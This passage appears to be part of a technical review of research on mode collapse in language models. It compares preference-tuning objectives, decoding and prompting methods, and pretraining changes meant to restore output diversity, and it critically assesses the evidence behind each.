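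Jain and colleagues therefore changed DARLING to take account of the task. They sorted requests into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For example, two stories differ if they have different plots, tones or genres, and two solutions to an arithmetic problem differ if they use different strategies. They used GPT-4o instead of the small classifier to judge the differences. For questions with one correct answer, they multiplied the reward by one minus the distance. In the example, each correct answer would then score 0.77 and the wrong one would score zero.

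In preliminary runs starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this version increased meaningful variety more than standard GRPO or the original DARLING, and it could suppress variety on questions with one answer. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain could reflect the model learning to match GPT-4o's judgments of difference.

### Whether ordinary preference tuning removes ideas

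The case for new objectives is weaker if standard ones don't reduce diversity. Jain and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with standard DPO and GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 10,000 prompts from either WildChat or UltraFeedback. They report that functional diversity, the number of answers a user would find meaningfully different, did not collapse and sometimes rose.

That seems to contradict the other studies. Lanchantin and colleagues started from the same Llama model, and the stories written from their DPO version's lists had 7.5% fewer distinct words. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary preference tuning lowered semantic diversity in all four of their models.

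The measures could explain the difference. Vocabulary and embedding distance can shrink while the number of ideas stays the same, and Jain and colleagues argue that such general measures often miss what users care about. They make this point about Diverse Preference Optimization, Soft Preference Learning and Chung and colleagues' (2025) method for more varied creative writing. In Jain and colleagues' study of 105 pairs of answers, GPT-4o's judgements correlated with human judgements at 0.90, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. But for creative writing, which made up more than half of the WildChat training prompts, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79, so GPT-4o had no advantage.

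The starting model also had little variety left to lose on this measure. Before the second round of preference tuning, the Llama model gave on average only 2.2 meaningfully different answers out of five to Jain and colleagues' creative test prompts, and 1.75 to their requests for advice. The lowest possible score is 1. The finding is good evidence that a second round of preference tuning need not reduce variety further, but it can't show that the first round was harmless.

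### What the comparisons can establish

These experiments all compare a new objective with ordinary preference tuning, and most also include results for the starting model. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Method | Starting model | Main comparison | What became more varied | Prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Starting model, SFT and DPO | Names, cities, jobs and words | The training prompt for personas; new titles for stories |
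| Soft Preference Learning (Slocum and colleagues) | Mistral 7B Instruct; Mistral 7B after SFT | DPO at several temperatures | Meaning and positions; successful solutions | New chat prompts; mathematics |
| QEMPO (Pan and colleagues) | Four Instruct models; one for mathematics | Starting model, RLHF and Soft Preference Learning | Wording, grammar and, slightly, meaning | A separate chat test; mathematics |
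| DARLING, as tested by Jain and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GRPO and a task-aware version | Meaningful differences, according to GPT-4o | The set-up does not specify them |

None of these main comparisons includes a base model, so they don't show how much of the variety lost since pretraining the new objectives recover. A model could become 20% more varied than an Instruct model and still be far less varied than its base model. The comparisons also don't show whether the objectives can overcome a preference that the base model already had, or only one that alignment added. Llama may have begun to use the name Astrid most often in pretraining or at any later stage, so removing that preference doesn't show where such preferences come from.

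The results count against the strongest claim about later fixes, that they cannot increase diversity at all. Without any change to pretraining, Diverse Preference Optimization made a finished assistant produce almost four times as many different first names from the same number of requests, while the reward model's average score stayed the same. But that was on the single prompt used in training, with short answers and a reward that gave all valid answers the same score. The gains were smaller for whole stories and general chat, where users usually notice mode collapse.

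Developers who control all of post-training also make the task harder than necessary if they start from an Instruct model. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept 93% of their base model's diversity without any term that rewarded variety. Developers who used a diversity objective from the first preference stage would have more good alternatives to sample and reward.

A sharper test would start with a favourite already measured in a base model. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a river in 87% of its assistant-style metaphors about time. Researchers would give this model one round of SFT, then train one copy with ordinary DPO and others with the new objectives, using metaphors about topics other than time. If the river's share fell well below 87% only in the copies trained with the new objectives, and readers liked the alternatives as much, changing the preference objective would have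 overcome a favourite inherited from the base model, on a topic absent from that training.

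## Prompting and decoding a finished model

Rewording a prompt or changing the sampling settings leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can bring back only answers the model can still produce. A missing answer may be suppressed, meaning the model rarely gives it by default but will in the right context, or unreachable, meaning no reasonable prompt or sampling setting produces it. Counting ordinary responses can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of answer are missing from them.

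### Why a higher temperature does so little

*SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy et al., 2024) describes a model that opened a game of rock paper scissors with rock 99 times out of 100. If the remaining 1% is paper, the odds are 99 to 1. A temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so at temperature 2 they become √99 to 1, or about 91% rock and 9% paper. Even a 60 to 40 split would need a temperature above 11.

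The same setting also applies to every other token, including those where the model was right to be confident. Suppose that at each ordinary step one suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. The effects of temperature would be:

| Temperature | Share of paper | Share of unsuitable tokens at each step | 100-token answers without any |
|---|---|---|---|
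| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 1% | 37% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 50% | almost none |

By the time paper is twice as common, most long answers contain an error.

Developers use top-p and similar cutoffs to remove this tail of unlikely tokens. A cutoff works well only if the model ranks suitable tokens above unsuitable ones, which Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues call order calibration in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). They found that models often fail to do this. To test a token, they forced the model to use it, let the model finish the text with its most likely tokens, and used a judge model to check whether the result was valid. In one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, they tried cutoffs as far down as the 80,000th-ranked token. The share of valid tokens among those kept fell sharply near the top of the ranking, but more valid tokens still appeared far down the list.

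The researchers repeated the test on ten open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, following the text for up to three tokens. The trade-off between keeping valid tokens and excluding invalid ones got worse with each token, even when they chose the best cutoff separately at every point. Larger models did only slightly better.

The losses from a cutoff multiply over the steps of an answer. If it discards 10% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the valid answers remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the reachable share shrinks exponentially for any cutoff that keeps nearly all answers valid, provided the trade-off recurs at enough steps. But their measure treats every kept token as equally likely. A real sampler draws unlikely tokens less often, so a few bad ones do less damage than the measure implies, and a few good ones add less variety.

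That second effect is the other problem they identify, shape calibration. The model puts most of its probability on a few valid tokens and leaves the other valid tokens in a long tail with the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Raising the temperature moves probability into the whole tail, including the invalid tokens, as in the table.

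Other work disagrees about how much decoding can achieve. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that simple changes to sampling or prompting were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) attributes collapse to the model's internal activity settling into a small region as it writes, and concludes that rules based only on token probabilities cannot reliably prevent it. But *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* proposes a decoding scheme that it describes as producing as many conceptually distinct results as a user wants, without access to the model's internals.

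### Asking for a distribution

A different prompt can change the ranking itself. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, use a method called Verbalized Sampling. They ask the model for five responses with a probability for each, and tell it to sample either from the full distribution or only from responses with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10. A program can then draw one response from the list, or the user can keep them all.

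How the program draws from a list affects how varied its output is. If the list gives the river metaphor a probability of 0.6 and four other metaphors 0.1 each, the program returns the river 60% of the time when it follows those probabilities and 20% of the time when it gives all five an equal chance.

Zhang and colleagues explain the method by assuming that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to a prompt. Asked for a joke, it tells one stock joke. Asked for five jokes, it gives a list, and asked for five jokes with probabilities, it describes a distribution, which may resemble the one it learned in pretraining. They checked this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states. Averaged over ten trials, its stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. When asked directly, the model kept naming a few states,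 such as California and Texas.

The proof shows only that a stated distribution can match the pretrained one. It also assumes total collapse, which would make the model return the same list every time. Six requests for five jokes each would then produce only five different jokes, so some of the variety seen in practice must come from differences between lists.

For creative writing, they used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 responses per prompt in lists of five. Semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. They also asked people to rate how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

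| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in diversity for jokes, but most of the gain for poems and stories came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

On factual questions with at least 20 right answers, the method also produced more of those answers while precision stayed near 100%. In simulated conversations about donating to charity, it brought the amounts donated closer to those of real people. In a third test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 maths questions for training smaller models. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three maths tests when trained on questions written with the method, 34.3% with questions from plain lists, and 30.6% with questions from direct requests.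 They averaged 32.8% without this training, so the repetitive questions from direct requests made them worse.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The basic version reduced the quality of creative writing somewhat, mainly in the smaller models. Writing several candidates also takes longer and costs more than writing one.

### How much of the base model's variety came back

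The claim that Verbalized Sampling "recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity" comes from one experiment, on poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30% at every stage.

After DPO, the model reached 66.8% of the base model's diversity with the prompt. Direct requests already reached 23.8%, so the prompt recovered about 56% of the diversity that had been lost. That is still a large effect for a change of wording, and it is good evidence that DPO had suppressed many alternatives without making them unreachable. But the comparison slightly overstates the prompt's effect, because each response in a list is generated with the earlier ones in context, which makes repeats easier to avoid than in independent samples.

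*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It concludes that, on simple questions, Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as or worse than a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after the plain request and 77.6% after the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

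Much of that gap came from the template rather than the probabilities. When the plain request used the same system-prompt template as Verbalized Sampling, it covered only 76.3% for GPT-4o and 83.0% for Llama. With the template held constant, the effect of adding probabilities ranged from a 5.7-point loss in coverage to a 6.3-point gain. The questions have known lists of answers, so this result doesn't contradict the human ratings for poems and stories. It suggests that someone who wants a list of facts can leave the probabilities out.

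### Borrowing words from the base model

When alternative answers are hard to get from a finished model, its base model may still produce them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two models as they generate an answer. In a preliminary test, ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into 8.13 groups with different meanings on average, compared with 2.58 for the Instruct version. A reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.28 and the Instruct model's at 7.62, so neither model was satisfactory alone.

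The best rule tested has two steps. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it. Otherwise, the base model writes the next token if the probability of its own most likely token is below a threshold γ, and the aligned model writes it if not. The program switches models only between words. Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text.

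Wang and colleagues tested the method on instructions, dialogue and creative writing. They paired each of 11 diversity measures with two quality measures and, for each pair, plotted how each method's results changed with its settings. The average area under the curve was 0.403 for their method and 0.261 for the best alternative, in which an aligned model inserts occasional words into a base model's text. They report a combined improvement in diversity and quality of 21.3%.

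Four human annotators also preferred the combined system's answers. On NoveltyBench, they rated the quality of these answers at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model's, and found them more diverse in 79% of comparisons. On WildChat prompts, the ratings were 3.83 and 3.44, and the annotators found the combined system's answers more diverse in 64% of comparisons. Pairing two aligned models under the same rule produced little benefit, which suggests that the variety came from the base model.

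The effect was smaller in a test based on the prompts from Jiang and colleagues. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 15% of the combined system's generations had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 5% for top-p sampling. At high values of γ, the system tended to end its answers too early. It also needs the weights of both models, so it can't be used with most commercial assistants.

The rule would probably not help when the base model and the aligned model have the same favourite. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.2 in the test above, so the base model wrote a word only when its top choice had a probability below 20%. In the assistant-style test by Fortier and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river 87% of the time. After "time is a", its top choice would almost certainly be above the threshold, so the aligned model would choose the metaphor, probably also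 a river. If γ were raised to 0.95, the base model would choose instead, but it would usually write "river" anyway. The system could avoid the river only if the base model had already taken the sentence in a different direction.

### Switching off written reasoning

Writing out its reasoning before answering might cause a model to give the same answer every time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the three Olmo 3 Think checkpoints by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer.

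Accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval, 18% on GSM8K, 28% on algebra and 32% on both geometry and HumanEval. Diversity barely changed. The largest changes were increases in the average distance between answers of 0.025 on IFEval and 0.046 on stories, about a sixth and a seventh of the respective gaps between the finished model and the base model.

On the two maths tasks, the answers contradicted each other more often without reasoning, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a wider range of wrong answers. They conclude that the training data built the collapse into the weights, and that changes at inference time alone cannot fix it.

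The first conclusion follows fairly well from the experiment, but the second is too broad. Removing the reasoning puts the model in a situation it was not trained for, and it is only one of many possible changes at inference time. Karouzos and colleagues did not ask for lists or distributions, for example. In Parikh's one-word census, 25 models also gave somewhat less conventional answers when reasoning was off, although the census measures agreement with other models rather than variety within one.

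### Shuffling the question

Puzzles with several known solutions can test whether a missing answer is reachable. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four models puzzles that required matching five items one-to-one with five values. The clues left two, four or six valid solutions, and the prompt said any of them would do.

When a problem had six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of each model's valid answers. If the models had chosen evenly, that share would have been about 26%, allowing for chance. The solutions that came last when Hou and Tang listed them in name order each appeared only 4% to 10% of the time. But the models could still find the rare solutions. When Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, however rarely they had given it before.

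The models behaved as if they filled in the item with the fewest remaining options first, tried values in the order the prompt listed them, and stopped at the first complete solution. On new puzzles where this rule and a simple search in name order gave different solutions, the rule matched 42% to 48% of answers from the three main models, while the search in name order matched 11% to 16%. Reversing the order of the values moved 42 to 49 percentage points of the answers towards the solution the rule predicted.

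If the order of the question determines the favourite, shuffling the order for each request should produce different favourites without flattening any probabilities. Hou and Tang measure this variety by breadth, which is the effective number of solutions divided by the number available. If four solutions have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the effective number is 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or 1.9, and the breadth is 48%.

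Shuffling the presentation or specifying a random search order raised breadth by 26 to 42 points on these puzzles, while the share of valid answers fell by at most 3 points. On logic puzzles written in ordinary language, breadth rose by 11 to 26 points and the share of valid answers fell by at most 4 points.

Telling the models to choose uniformly at random worked less well than shuffling in all three main models. Hou and Tang tried only one such instruction and say its failure does not show that prompts for diversity fail in general. But the result is consistent with earlier sections, in which models that could describe an even distribution still gave the same number nearly every time.

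The method does not transfer directly to metaphors about time, because they have no list of values to shuffle. "Reachable" also means something different for them. When a clue leaves only one solution, the model still has to work that solution out. The closest equivalent for metaphors would be to ask for a comparison with a glacier, which almost any model could write. But a user who wants fresh ideas doesn't know to ask for a glacier, so for that user an answer is reachable only if a prompt can bring it out without naming it, as Verbalized Sampling is meant to do.

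### When instructions stop working

Training can also make a model less responsive to explicit instructions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model favours one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from steerability loss, in which it can no longer adopt another perspective on request. A model that recommends a meat dish by default has lost little if it still recommends a vegan one when asked.

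The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question offered two reasonable actions that reflected opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each value, making twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They reserved about half of the questions, including all those on work and family, for testing.

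At each checkpoint, the team asked the test questions in three ways. They used a neutral prompt to measure the model's default answers. In the steering prompt, they told the model to answer according to one end of the value, and they counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both ends. In the recognition prompt, they asked the model which action expressed a given end, without asking it to adopt that end.

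Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high, declined as training continued, and was near zero in the final Llama models. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, and some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

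On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. So steering usually failed because the models no longer matched the description to the right action, not because they identified the requested answer but didn't give it.

Dierking and colleagues point out that these figures don't describe ordinary assistants, because the training was deliberately one-sided. The multiple-choice scores also compare the probabilities of the two answer letters, and in three SFT runs the model ended up giving almost no probability to either letter, so the scores from those runs are weak evidence of what it would write.

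Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama models on recognition questions for both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on the test questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. Even so, a small number of updates is unlikely to have taught the models the opposing values from scratch. Fine-tuning may therefore recover a missing answer when prompting fails.

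## Changes made in pretraining itself

If pretraining causes mode collapse, developers should be able to prevent it by changing the pretraining data or objective. Few researchers have tried, because each attempt requires training a model from scratch. The most direct test on open-ended writing used models of at most 2.5 billion parameters.

### Choosing a subject before writing

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, treat an answer as the result of two choices: what to write about and how to write it. If x is the prompt, y the answer and z a short description of the answer's content, then

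P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all descriptions z. R is the spread of subjects, and Q is the way the model writes about a given subject. Ordinary SFT changes both. Springer and colleagues want it to improve Q and leave R as it was after pretraining.

Annotation-anchored training starts in pretraining. It splits each document at its blank lines, and another model, Qwen3-30B, writes a few tags for each piece, such as "topic: family relationships" or "location: Paris". The new model trains on the document with each piece's tags placed before it, so it learns to predict what a text might turn to next and to write text that fits the tags.

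For SFT, the same tagger labels every example answer. The model trains on the prompt, the tags and the answer in that order, but the loss leaves out the tags, except in 0.3% of examples, where it includes the tag names but not their values to keep the format stable. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, with almost no direct training on which tags to choose. When a user sends a request, the model first generates tags, which the user doesn't need to see, and then an answer that fits them.

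Suppose a pretrained model would choose a river tag for 20% of metaphors about time, while 85% of the metaphors in the SFT data use a river. Ordinary SFT pushes the river's share towards 85%. If the tags are left out of the loss, the model still learns from the same examples how to write a river metaphor, but the share should stay near 20%. If the pretrained model already chose the river tag 87% of the time, the method would preserve that preference. The method therefore addresses collapse that SFT causes, even though it requires a change to pretraining.

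Leaving the tags out of the loss doesn't freeze R either. The same weights produce tags and answers, so training on the answers can still shift the choice of tags.

### How much of the gap it closed

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters on 12, 20 and 50 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on the Tulu 3 SFT examples. The baseline models had the same sizes and token counts but no tags, and went through ordinary SFT. In the main test, each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for eight features, including the location, the genre and the main character's name. The diversity score is the average entropy of those labels:

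| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the gap closed | 73% | 56% | 85% |

If the scores are in bits, ordinary SFT left the largest model with about a third as many effective labels per feature as its base model. Annotation-anchored training reduced this drop in diversity score from 1.68 to 0.26, which is the sixfold improvement reported in the paper's abstract. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* claims in its plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that the benefit grows with model size. The evidence for that is thin, since the method removed 73%, 56% and 85% of the drop at the three sizes.

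The gain came with little loss of ability. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the largest models averaged 62.3% with the method and 62.4% without it. On GSM8K, they scored 36.4% with it and 35.4% without it. The method also increased diversity on three sets of conversational prompts.

The story scores probably overstate the method's benefit, because Qwen3-30B both wrote the tags and judged the stories, and some of its labels, such as location, match the kinds of tag the model samples. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the largest models scored 8.10 with the method and 7.39 without it at the same temperature, a gain of 0.71, which is half the 1.42 in the table. The paper reports no GPT-5.4 score for the base model, so the share of the gap that the method closes under that judge is unknown.

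### Whether the method needs new pretraining

Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone cannot recover the effect. They tested this by starting from an ordinary base model and using tags only in SFT. The 1-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 after ordinary SFT and 7.67 with the full method. So about 40% of the full method's gain came without any change to pretraining.

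This run also differed from the full method by including the tags in its loss. The model hadn't seen tags before, so it learned them from the SFT answers, along with those answers' narrow range of subjects. The result therefore doesn't isolate the value of tagged pretraining. The paper doesn't test it, but a developer might get much of the benefit by briefly training an existing base model on tagged documents, then leaving the tags out of the loss in SFT.

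Tagged pretraining made answers more varied only when the model sampled a plan, in the form of tags, before writing. When the largest annotation-anchored model answered without generating tags first, its score fell to 7.01, barely above the 6.88 from ordinary SFT.

None of these models went through preference tuning, which could undo the benefit. Rewarding good answers also indirectly rewards the tags that lead to them, so the model could learn to choose a few safe subjects. The computing time for tagging is a smaller obstacle. Tagging the corpus of about 60 billion tokens took roughly three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with two days to pretrain the largest model. Developers can reuse the tags for other models.

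### Larger models and wider gaps

Springer and colleagues also gave the story test to released models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. NoveltyBench had already found that larger tuned models were less varied under direct requests. The gap between base and tuned models remained when Springer and colleagues asked for ideas first or for up to 32 stories at once. Asking for several stories did narrow the gap, and it kept Llama's diversity roughly constant across sizes.

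The diversity of tuned models falls as that of their base models rises, which suggests that post-training itself reduces diversity, beyond any narrowness inherited from the base model. Springer and colleagues propose that larger models fit the SFT data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. In their own runs, models with a lower loss on held-out SFT data wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more SFT examples.

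A controlled experiment supports this explanation. It used 2.5-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories, with 5, 14 or 48 topics per set. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's stories followed the variety in its training set. The sets were about the same size, so the choice of SFT examples must have caused the difference. Annotation-anchored models were much less sensitive to the number of topics.

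The scaling result is weaker evidence against latent convergence, because the base models were continuing a story opening, not writing as assistants. West and Potts also found that the larger base model was less varied when choosing random integers. The pattern was also weaker in the three model sizes that Springer and colleagues trained themselves. The gap between base and ordinary SFT models went from 1.38 to 1.83 to 1.68, and diversity after SFT hardly changed with size.

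### Is the "AI voice" independent of alignment?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that fine-tuning cannot fix the "AI voice" because alignment does not cause it. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each of 13 released models. Each feature's frequency in a model's texts was then divided by its frequency in a sample of pretraining text, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

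Four base models had instruction-tuned partners. Their average ratios were:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. Mahapatra treats the base and tuned models as indistinguishable because every p-value is above 0.25. But a high p-value can also mean that the data are too noisy to detect a real difference. This test has so little power that the average rose thirteenfold in one pair and more than doubled in two others without reaching significance, so its result is no evidence that the models are equal.

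Much of the noise comes from rare features. Headers were 2,097 times as common in the tuned OLMo model's texts as in its corpus, Dolma, and that one ratio accounts for more than four fifths of the model's average. But headers were also about 800 times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, and Mahapatra used the Pile as the corpus for most of the other models. The ratio for OLMo would be about 2.6 if measured against the Pile. The thirteenfold rise is therefore not good evidence that tuning changed OLMo's style either. The Mistral comparison is also flawed, because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model.

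All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, such as an analysis of remote work. People, too, write "in conclusion" more often in essays than in the mixture of text that makes up a pretraining corpus. Mahapatra accepts this and includes such "context shift" in the explanation, but the proper comparison would then be with human essays on the same subjects. Style frequencies also don't measure mode collapse, since a model could use semicolons as often as people do and still compare time to a river in every answer.

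### Penalising confidence during pretraining

Mahapatra's proposed remedy is to subtract λ times the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities from the pretraining loss, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. Four models with 410 million parameters, trained from scratch on text from the Pile, gave these results:

| λ | Average style ratio | Perplexity | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
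| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra recommends λ = 5 because it gave the most varied wording and brought the average style ratio closer to 1 than it was without the penalty. But it also made perplexity 16 times as high, so the model predicts real text much worse. Random words would also score well on distinct-4, which measures varied wording. The weakest penalty came closest to human style frequencies and raised perplexity only slightly, so it looks like the better choice.

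Even that conclusion is doubtful, because an average ratio near 1 can hide large errors. If one feature appears at twice its normal frequency and another never appears, their ratios average 1. The paper's figures also conflict. Its separate ratios for each feature average about 1.1 with no penalty and 0.65 at λ = 5, which would put the unpenalised model closer to human text. The publicly released Pythia model of the same size, trained with no penalty, scored 1.13 in Mahapatra's survey, which is closer to 1 than the 0.78 that is supposedly better than the leading commercial models' scores.

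Mahapatra did not fine-tune any of the four models, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty's effect would survive post-training or whether fine-tuning could have had the same effect.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the pretraining loss and then continued to a later stage of training. They multiplied the loss for each correct token by a weight of π^(1 − (1 − π)^β), where π is the probability the model gave that token. Setting β to 0 makes the weight 1, which is ordinary pretraining. For a token with probability 0.5, setting β to 0.5 lowers the weight to about 0.82, which leaves the model's probabilities flatter. Setting β to −0.25 raises the weight to about 1.14, which makes the model more confident.

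They trained models with 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics with no KL penalty. The models with flatter output distributions lost their entropy quickly early in reinforcement learning. At the two smaller sizes, they also did consistently worse than the more confident models, even on the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, a measure that rewards useful variety.

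This result suggests that randomness at each token does not necessarily provide ideas that later training can use. The evidence is weaker for metaphors or stories, because the later training covered only mathematics and the pipeline had no SFT or preference stage.

### Next-token prediction as a suspect

Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may result from the basic training objectives. But a model that learned next-token prediction perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so any narrowing must come from imperfect learning.

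Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested whether OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo produce less varied text than their training data, which are public. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the original continuations with the models'. They measured variety as the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after allowing for the variety of the openings. With plain sampling from the model's probabilities, OLMo scored 297 and its training text scored 339, a shortfall of 12%. The shortfall was about 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo.

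Some narrowing probably occurs in pretraining, but these differences are modest, and the continuations were only two to four tokens long. Wu and Farnia also propose a remedy that doesn't change the model, which is to generate several continuations for each opening and give more weight to the unusual ones.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, suggest why next-token prediction might be a poor way for a model to learn variety. The writer of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." has to think of the punchline before the question. But a model in training sees "shoes" and "spies" before it has to predict "sneakers", so it can learn to link two given words without learning to plan a joke around a punchline.

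They turned this into a task on an artificial network in which the model names two "children" and then their shared "parent". With 10 parents and 100 children each, a learner that chooses the parent first needs on the order of 1,000 examples, while one that predicts the second child from the first needs on the order of 100,000. The difference is in how much data each needs, so the second learner's disadvantage should shrink as the training set grows.

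As an alternative, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models partly to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, from the prompt alone. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised the share of outputs that were valid, new and different from each other nearly fivefold on this task and a similar one. But they changed the objective only in fine-tuning, after Google had pretrained Gemma. If next-token prediction is at fault, their result suggests that fine-tuning can partly make up for it, at least on toy tasks. On news summaries, diversity rose slightly for larger GPT-2 models and not at all for smaller ones.

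Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string before each training example and a new string before each request. The models then gave varied outputs even when the program always picked the most likely token. The method needs special training, and the team doesn't know whether it works on realistic text. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) explores random strings through prompting alone.

### The missing comparison

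None of these studies compares a pretraining change with a strong post-alignment intervention on the same model. Springer and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary SFT. They tested prompts that ask for several stories on the released Qwen and Llama models, but reported no such results for the baselines they trained themselves. Verbalized Sampling or Spectrum Tuning might have closed much of the gap for those baselines. Spectrum Tuning roughly matched base models on new free-text tasks without any change to pretraining.

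In an older study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison for other behaviour. They marked each sentence or line of the training text as good or bad, then asked the model for good text. They trained 124-million-parameter models with the marks from the start, or only for the last half or tenth of training. The aim was to avoid toxic language, personal data and badly formatted code, and marking from the start worked best on all three. For personal data, the average scores were 0.0013 with marks throughout, 0.0018 for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth, where lower is better.

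Early changes can therefore work better than later ones, although the later training came fairly close when it had half the budget. The marks taught the model to avoid writing like part of its training text, which is a different goal from restoring variety. In the toxicity and personal data experiments, models trained with marks from the start wrote slightly less varied text than ordinary models.
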